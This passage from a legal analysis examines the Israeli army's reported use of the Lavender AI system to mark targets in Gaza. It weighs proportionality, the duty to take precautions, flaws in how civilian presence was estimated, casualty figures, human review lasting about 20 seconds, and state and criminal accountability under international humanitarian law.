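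Stricter American or earlier Israeli limits do not prove that 20 expected civilian deaths for one junior fighter would be excessive, because those limits were policy, and armies may set policies stricter than the law requires. Israel's leaders also believed after 7 October that the country faced an existential threat, and its troops would soon meet these men in battle. Some states count an attack's contribution to the wider operation as part of its military advantage, but anyone who adds up the advantage of thousands of strikes must also add up the families killed in them. Civilians still count in the proportionality assessment when Hamas operates among them.

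One officer called these men "garbage targets" because they mattered so little to the fighting. If that description is fair, a strike on one of them that was expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians was very probably disproportionate, unless his file contained something unusual.

### Weapon, time and place

Bombing a man at home at night appears to maximise civilian harm, because his family is most likely to be there then. Schmitt and Schauss list tracking a target until he is away from civilians as one tactic that can avoid such harm. The Israeli army had experience of this tactic because, Kingsley reports, before the war it could target rank-and-file militants only when they were alone outside.

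If an army waits for a fighter to leave home, he may disappear into a tunnel or attack soldiers in the meantime. Following thousands of men also takes drones and analysts that an army at war needs elsewhere. IHL lets a commander consider all of this, but Schmitt and Schauss would treat a precaution as infeasible only if its military disadvantage were excessive compared with the civilian harm at stake. By that test, waiting may be infeasible when a man is about to launch a rocket. It would usually be feasible when a junior fighter is asleep, since the army risks losing one minor target and a strike could kill his family.

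The same reasoning applies to the choice of bomb. Schmitt and Schauss accept that an attacker may save scarce weapons for later phases of a war, so the shortage of guidance kits was a legitimate consideration. But if a man was too unimportant to justify an expensive bomb, killing him offered little military advantage. The army's reported decision not to strike junior men in high-rises shows that it could let some of them go.

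The duty to warn is harder to apply when the target is a person. When Israel targeted al-Najjar in 2014, it telephoned two neighbours and dropped a small projectile on the roof, and everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. In 2023 it gave no warning. The law requires a warning only where circumstances permit, and one that lets the target escape defeats the purpose of the attack. If an army cannot warn the family, it has more reason to consider attacking at another time or place.

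An attacker must also take feasible steps to find out how many civilians are inside. The reported method was flawed because it applied the neighbourhood's departure rate to each house. If half the neighbourhood had left, the software counted five people in a house that normally held ten. But families tend to leave or stay together, and Where's Daddy? picked out houses to which a resident had just returned. If half the families had left entirely and half had stayed, such a house would hold ten people. The method sometimes overcounted, because the family had fled and only the fighter remained, but it undercounted even more where displaced relatives had moved in. Kingsley describes a house in Gaza City where 16 people lived before the war and 52 were sheltering when a strike on a nearby tunnel hit it in November 2023. The formula would have suggested only a handful of occupants. By two survivors'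 count, at least 42 people died.

Senior US special operations officers raised concerns about the model from November 2023, and Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use drones more to look for civilians. After such warnings, a commander with a drone available could not reasonably rely on the model alone. The IDF says it combines various methods to make the most accurate estimate that circumstances allow. If it did so for a given house, this criticism does not apply to that strike. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF described how it chooses munitions but did not say whether officers considered waiting. If, as A. said, the army bombed homes as a first option and nobody looked for an alternative, it breached its duty to take precautions in every such strike where a safer opportunity was feasible.

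### When the target may not be there

If the reported 90 percent is the chance that the army has the right person, and there is an independent 80 percent chance that he is at home when the bomb lands, the chance of hitting the intended fighter is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent. If 100 such strikes each killed everyone in a house with ten civilians besides the target, they would kill 72 fighters, 1,000 other residents and eight men wrongly marked as fighters. That is 14 civilians per fighter, though the figure in each strike file would have been ten.

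The treaty refers to the advantage "anticipated" but has no rule for an advantage that is only 72 percent likely. Schmitt and Schauss would take into account the probability of both the advantage and the harm, including the chance of misidentification. They offer this as a way of thinking, not as arithmetic. On their approach, the attacker should discount the value of killing the fighter by roughly a quarter. The attacker should also discount the harm for uncertainty, but deaths are close to certain when a bomb flattens an occupied house. Prosecutors at the Yugoslavia tribunal made a similar argument in the Croatian shelling case, though a prosecution brief does not have the authority of a ruling.

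Other experts prefer a probability threshold. In a Harvard manual on air warfare, "expected" and "anticipated" mean more likely than not, so a 72 percent chance would meet the threshold. If the advantage counts in full once the threshold is met, an attacker would treat a 51 percent chance of killing the target as a certainty and a 49 percent chance as worthless. Discounting the advantage according to its probability makes more sense, but it is a scholarly proposal, not settled law.

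The discount matters most in close cases. Adil Haque, in Just Security's *Proportionality and Doubt*, argues that a commander who cannot tell whether the expected harm would be excessive must hold fire. He sees no reason to treat this doubt differently from doubt about whether bystanders are civilians, since the risk of excessive harm is the same. The Red Cross commentary on the Protocol supports him, stating that civilian interests should prevail where there is reason for hesitation. His opponents can cite the fairly broad margin of judgement that the commentary also grants commanders, but that margin does not permit commanders to attack without having reached a judgement.

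Checking just before a strike that the man was home would often do more good than any formula. If the check raised the chance that he was there from 80 to 95 percent, the chance of hitting the intended fighter would rise to about 86 percent, and the number of failed strikes would fall by nearly half. One officer said they sometimes skipped this check. Where it was feasible, skipping it breached the duty to take precautions.

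### What the casualty database can prove

In August 2025, *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian, reported figures from a classified list of 47,653 people whom Israeli intelligence considered active in the two groups' military wings. As of May 2025, the list recorded 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, about 8,900 in all. Gaza's Health Ministry had counted some 53,000 dead by then. About 83 percent of those dead were therefore not listed as dead fighters, or about five people for each one who was.

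The IDF's first reply did not dispute the findings. Three weeks later it called the figures incorrect. Mohr (2025), in *How 3 outlets distorted Gaza casualty data*, set out five objections from Salo Aizenberg of the media-monitoring group HonestReporting:

- The ministry's total includes natural deaths and people killed by Hamas.
- The list leaves out the groups' political wings.
- It leaves out smaller armed groups.
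- It misses wartime recruits killed before the army obtained the groups' documents.
- It counts only dead fighters whom the army could identify by name.

The last three objections are strong, and +972 Magazine acknowledged that the database probably undercounts dead militants. "At least 83 percent" is therefore too strong a claim. The objection about political wings is legally weak, since political work alone does not make someone a lawful target. The total death toll may also be too low, since many bodies remain under rubble. If the army's former chief of staff was right that Israel had killed 20,000 militants, civilians would still make up about 62 percent of the 53,000 dead. Intelligence sources dismissed some of the higher public figures for militant deaths as exaggerations by the army's Southern Command.

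No version of the ratio can show that a particular strike was disproportionate. *Strategic Proportionality*, an article in the journal International Law Studies, points out that the proportionality rule applies to specific attacks. The rule also depends on what the attacker expected. The total combines deaths from air strikes and ground fighting. It includes deaths from attacks on tunnels and weapons stores, which can bring a large military advantage without killing any fighters. It also includes any civilians whom soldiers shot deliberately, but those killings would violate the rule of distinction rather than proportionality.

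For the same reasons, a low ratio of civilian to fighter deaths cannot show that an army acted lawfully. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) reports that in December 2023 an IDF spokesman called two dead civilians for each fighter "tremendously positive". He may have meant the separate rule on proportionate self-defence, which applies to a war as a whole. Neither his ratio nor the 83 percent figure cited by the army's critics can show whether a strike on a particular house was proportionate.

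Casualty counts are more useful when matched to individual strikes. The monitoring group Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. If the army's estimates for those strikes were mostly far lower than the death tolls, commanders should soon have stopped trusting them, and later attacks based on them would be hard to defend as reasonable. But eleven officers told Kingsley and his colleagues that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even in its own reviews.

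## Human control and accountability when approval takes seconds

The officers and the IDF agree that a human approved every strike. Critics answer that a 20-second approval is human control in name only. They usually appeal to "meaningful human control", a standard that campaigners and diplomats developed for a different kind of weapon.

### A standard from the debate on autonomous weapons

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Article 36, a British advocacy group, began calling in 2013 for meaningful human control over individual attacks with such weapons. It chose the word "meaningful" because a human is involved somewhere in using almost every weapon. In the group's view, a person who presses a fire button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not control the attack. States have discussed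 these weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, and many have taken up the phrase. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves more room for autonomous weapons.

No IHL treaty contains the phrases "human in the loop" or "meaningful human control". Even as the officers described it, Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, since it produces names and people decide whether to bomb. Wolf points out that a decision-support system has a human in the loop by definition, so the label does not indicate how carefully that person works. An army does not break the law merely by falling short of meaningful human control, but it does if its staff fail to verify a target or weigh the civilian harm. Those duties presuppose a person who is able to carry them out. Mimran and Dahan, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, defend the Israeli account but reason similarly.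 IHL judges an attack by what a reasonable military commander would have done, which they take to mean a human commander.

UN talks concentrated on autonomous weapons for over a decade and left decision-support tools like Lavender largely unregulated, according to the Asser Institute's *Experts urge immediate safeguards on military use of AI Decision-Support systems* (2025). In December 2024 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI more broadly. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* followed in April 2025. Jonathan Horowitz, an ICRC lawyer, told The National (2025) that the top priority for decision-support systems was to retain human control and judgment. The ICRC goes further on autonomous weapons, for which it wants a binding treaty with clear prohibitions.

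The UN's informal exchanges on military AI, held in Geneva in June 2026, could not make binding rules. Human Rights Watch's briefing for the meeting, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions.

### Time, information and the power to refuse

*The 'Need' for Speed* (Bo and Dorsey, 2024) made the critics' case the day after the April report appeared. It argued that if staff cannot "delve deep into the target", it is hard to see how the software helps an army take precautions, and that the speed and volume of its output may leave no role for human judgement. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) extended this argument to the whole targeting process, arguing that software that identifies and nominates targets can narrow or even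 exclude human involvement in legally important decisions.

To catch a mistake, a reviewer needs time to look, information that could show the software to be wrong, and enough authority to say no. According to the officers, the people reviewing junior suspects had little time and hardly any information, because they no longer had to open the raw intelligence. On the authority to say no, *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) cites an intelligence officer who described pressure from above to bring more targets.

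Critics also point to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and its operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software.

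Schmitt, in his Lieber Institute article, replies that soldiers often trust their own instincts more than a machine, that commanders in particular dislike losing control of a decision, and that too much scepticism can also endanger civilians. He is probably right about commanders in general, but automation bias may be the wrong diagnosis here, because the officers described an instruction that no further check was necessary. An article in JUSTICE, a magazine of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, recommends simulations that teach commanders to notice when a system behaves oddly. Training can reduce a bias, but it does not help much when officers are ordered to skip the check.

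Speed would matter even if Lavender never made a mistake, because each additional lawful target attacked at home puts another family at risk. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) looks at how such tools let an army generate more lawful targets, and faster.

### What 20 seconds can check, and who checked afterwards

Twenty seconds may have been plenty for the check the officers described, which established only whether the target was male. The other kind of check Wolf describes, judging whether the software's result looks right, takes much longer. Wolf says the reviewer would need to see at least some of the data behind the result, and that success would depend on the reviewer's time, training and working hours, and on how understandable the software is. A reviewer could probably not do this in 20 seconds for a score built from many weak signals.

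Schmitt finds the criticism of the 20-second approval "somewhat isolated from the broader targeting context". Most professional armies verify a target in a series of steps, and looking at Lavender's output is only one of them. Mimran and Dahan describe a later step in which legal advisers, operational advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers examine the proposed target in a "target room".

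Whether this answers the critics depends on what the later reviewers examined. B. said a separate assessment of collateral damage followed his check. If that assessment covered only the house, the bomb and the number of neighbours, nobody rechecked whether the man was a fighter, and further approvals would not have caught a mistaken identification. Mimran and Dahan say the target room also verifies the facts behind a proposal, and the IDF says a second intelligence officer approves each identification. If so, it matters much less that B.'s check took only 20 seconds.

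Even defenders such as Mimran and Dahan call the practice that the officers described alarming, if the report is accurate. They accept that automation bias is hard to avoid in intense fighting, and they want separate approval and legal review for every target, "without exceptions".

### How much checking was feasible

The duty to verify extends only to what is feasible, so the table estimates how much staff time longer checks would have taken. It assumes that staff checked all 37,000 names and that each analyst worked one twelve-hour shift a day. Five hours is the upper end of the range The Washington Post reported for vetting a recommendation.

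| Time per name | Total work | Twelve-hour shifts | Time for 20 analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 17 | Less than a day |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 hours | 257 | 13 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 15,417 | More than two years |

Twenty analysts could have given every name five minutes in about two weeks. Israel called up some 300,000 reservists that October, so finding 20 analysts should have been possible, although few reservists can assess raw Arabic intelligence. The benefit could also have been large. Suppose that 3,700 of the names belonged to civilians and that a five-minute check caught half of them. The checks would then have taken about 100 minutes of work for each civilian removed from the list. If they caught only one in ten, they would have taken a little over eight hours per civilian removed. Nobody has published a detection rate, and five-minute checks might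 have caught very few.

An army has to verify only the people it is about to attack, and it can attack fewer of them if it lacks time. Spending 20 seconds on each name is therefore not excused by the fact that five hours per name was impossible in the first weeks of the war. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that an army that chooses a fast method of attack cannot use lack of time to justify skipping precautions. This argument is most persuasive when the army decides how quickly to act, as it does when the target is asleep at home.

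Elliott made a similar calculation for the army's lawyers. The Israeli air force said it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour. Mimran had estimated that at most about 50 lawyers served the command responsible for Gaza, and Elliott guessed that ten of them would have been reviewing targets at any one time. Each lawyer would then have had about 17 minutes per target. Elliott thought it implausible that they could review targets diligently at this pace.

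Seventeen minutes is about 50 times as long as 20 seconds, and it may be enough to assess a rocket launcher in a field. But the figure is weak evidence about Lavender because it counts every kind of target, including sites that the army may have checked years earlier, and covers days before the army reportedly approved sweeping use of Lavender's results. The number of lawyers is also a guess, and with 20 lawyers the time per target would double.

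Cox, the former judge advocate who criticised Elliott's sources, objected to the premise. He had taken part in thousands of legal reviews and several times averted strikes that he believed would have killed civilians. He still considers a lawyer's review of every file good practice when feasible, but not a legal requirement, because commanders can learn to apply the law themselves.

He also rejected Elliott's view that the intelligence staff who find targets should stay separate from the operations staff who choose the bombs. In his experience the two groups work side by side, and separating them would put civilians at greater risk. Elliott replied by citing an Australian inquiry into special forces in Afghanistan, which found that operations staff had become so involved in intelligence work that they got around the limits on targeting.

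Cox is right that the law does not require a lawyer to read every file. Additional Protocol I requires armies to make legal advisers available to commanders. But, as Elliott replied, Israel itself cites legal review as evidence that its strikes are lawful. If the lawyers had little time for each file, or never saw some of them, this part of its defence is much weaker, even though Israel has broken no rule about lawyers.

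### State and criminal responsibility

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they disobey orders. Schmitt reminds Israel of this rule, which is in Article 7 of the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. The IDF's denial that its policy was to rely on Lavender listings is therefore largely irrelevant to Israel's own liability. If analysts relied on a listing, and attacks followed that a feasible check would have prevented, Israel breached its duty to verify targets, regardless of its policy.

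Finding a court is harder. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction in some form. South Africa's case against Israel rests on the Genocide Convention, so the judges cannot decide in that case whether a failure to verify targets was a separate breach of IHL.

A person who breaches humanitarian law is not always guilty of a crime. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), attacking civilians is a war crime if the attacker does it intentionally. An analyst who carelessly approves a name, believing that the man is a fighter, does not intend to attack a civilian. Scharf and Bazzy ask whether relying on a faulty output was a reasonable mistake. The statute is more favourable to the accused, because Article 32 excuses a factual mistake that removes the required intent or knowledge and does not require the mistake to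 be reasonable. An officer who knew that a man worked in civil defence, but attacked him because the army counted such workers as operatives, would usually have no excuse, because that is a mistake about the law.

An attacker who knows of a 10 percent error rate still thinks that the man targeted in a single strike is very probably a fighter, and so does not know that the strike will hit a civilian. But if errors are independent, the chance that a group of 44 marked men includes at least one civilian is 1 − 0.9⁴⁴, or about 99 percent. A senior officer who had seen the result of the sample and approved the whole list knew that civilians were on it. ICC judges have interpreted knowledge of a future consequence as virtual certainty that it will occur, and a prosecutor could argue that this officer had that certainty.

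This argument is too broad. Every commander of a long air campaign knows that some strikes will hit the wrong people, and that knowledge doesn't make the campaign a deliberate attack on civilians. A court would probably want evidence that the officer knew what kinds of civilians the program was marking and let the attacks go ahead anyway.

Judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal applied a lower standard in the Galić case, accepting recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians. Under that standard, an officer who knew of a one-in-ten risk and dropped an easy check could well be convicted. Scharf and Bazzy want the ICC to accept a similar standard, but its judges have so far read the statute as excluding recklessness unless a specific provision allows it.

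In a prosecution for launching an excessive attack, the estimate of civilian deaths in the strike file matters more than Lavender's error rate. The prosecutor must prove that the attacker knew the harm would be clearly excessive, and an approved estimate of 15 or 20 deaths for one junior fighter would be strong evidence of what he expected. But the ICC's Elements of Crimes require the attacker to have made that value judgement himself, and an officer who merely applied a preset limit could claim that he never did. Allowing this defence would be perverse, because IHL requires him to make the assessment, but the wording leaves room for it.

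### Whether there is a responsibility gap

Human Rights Watch says that military AI creates an accountability gap, and Scharf and Bazzy write of an "accountability chasm". But in the officers' account, people set the threshold, approved sweeping use of the results after seeing the sample, and authorised each bomb. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, similarly told +972 Magazine that how the army uses these systems depends on human decisions.

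There may be no crime that fits cases like Lavender. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to act. The doctrine is attractive here because "should have known" is close to negligence. But it applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and an analyst who made an honest mistake did not commit one.

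Scharf and Bazzy would solve this by treating the software as a "digital subordinate" and extending the commander's duties to developers, operators and procurement officers. But they accept that software has no intent of its own, and if it cannot commit a crime, the commander has no crime to prevent or punish. Judges could get around this only by dropping the requirement of an underlying crime, but states should make that change by treaty.

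They also propose convicting people as accessories, following the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. The ICC convicted him in 2014 for contributing to an attack on the village of Bogoro, partly by supplying weapons. But Katanga knew that the attackers meant to commit crimes. A programmer who helps analysts find people they believe to be fighters is in a different position, unless he knows that they are attacking civilians. Mimran and Dahan oppose criminal liability for designers altogether, because the commander makes the final decision.

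Most of this accountability gap is older than AI. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after the military mistook an aid worker for a militant. The Pentagon disciplined nobody. International criminal law has always had trouble dealing with careless killing in war. National military law can punish negligence, but often does so only if the army wants it to. Software like Lavender makes the problem worse by dividing one decision among many people, who can then blame each other. It can also help investigators, because a computer can store a score and the time of an approval, while an analyst's hunch leaves no record.

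### Investigation, weapons review and rulings

States must investigate suspected war crimes by their own forces. Mimran and Dahan warn that a system whose output nobody can explain may hinder such investigations. Scharf and Bazzy add that if the software has changed since the strike, experts may be unable to reconstruct how it worked at the time. An army can prevent much of this difficulty by keeping the score, the threshold and the underlying data for every strike.

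Official silence can obstruct accountability more than opaque software does. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) open *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* with the American bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed at least 157 people. When they wrote in mid-July, the US Department of Defense had still not issued a statement on it.

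Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Mimran and Dahan regard Lavender as a new means of warfare that Israel ought to review. But Israel has not joined the Protocol, and lawyers disagree about whether customary international law imposes the same duty. Scharf and Bazzy think it does not, while Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, think it arguably does.

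A review might not have changed much. Assaad and Dorsey accept that Lavender could in principle pass one, because the trouble lies mainly in how an army uses it. They also warn that armies may start using a tool for purposes that reviewers did not approve. Their example is the Pentagon's Project Maven, which began as software for analysing video before operators started using it for targeting. According to the officers, Lavender's role changed in a similar way two weeks into the war, from an auxiliary tool to the main basis for marking junior suspects. The army would have had to repeat any pre-war review to cover that use.

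In November 2024, ICC judges issued arrest warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and the former defence minister Yoav Gallant. They found reasonable grounds to believe that both men were responsible, as civilian superiors, for intentional attacks on civilians. The judges said the prosecutor's material allowed this finding for only two incidents, and their public summary does not mention Lavender. The same month, a UN special committee on Israeli practices in the occupied territories reported that AI-assisted targeting with minimal human oversight showed Israel's disregard for the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters. The committee has representatives from three states, Israel does not cooperate with it, and its findings are not legally binding.
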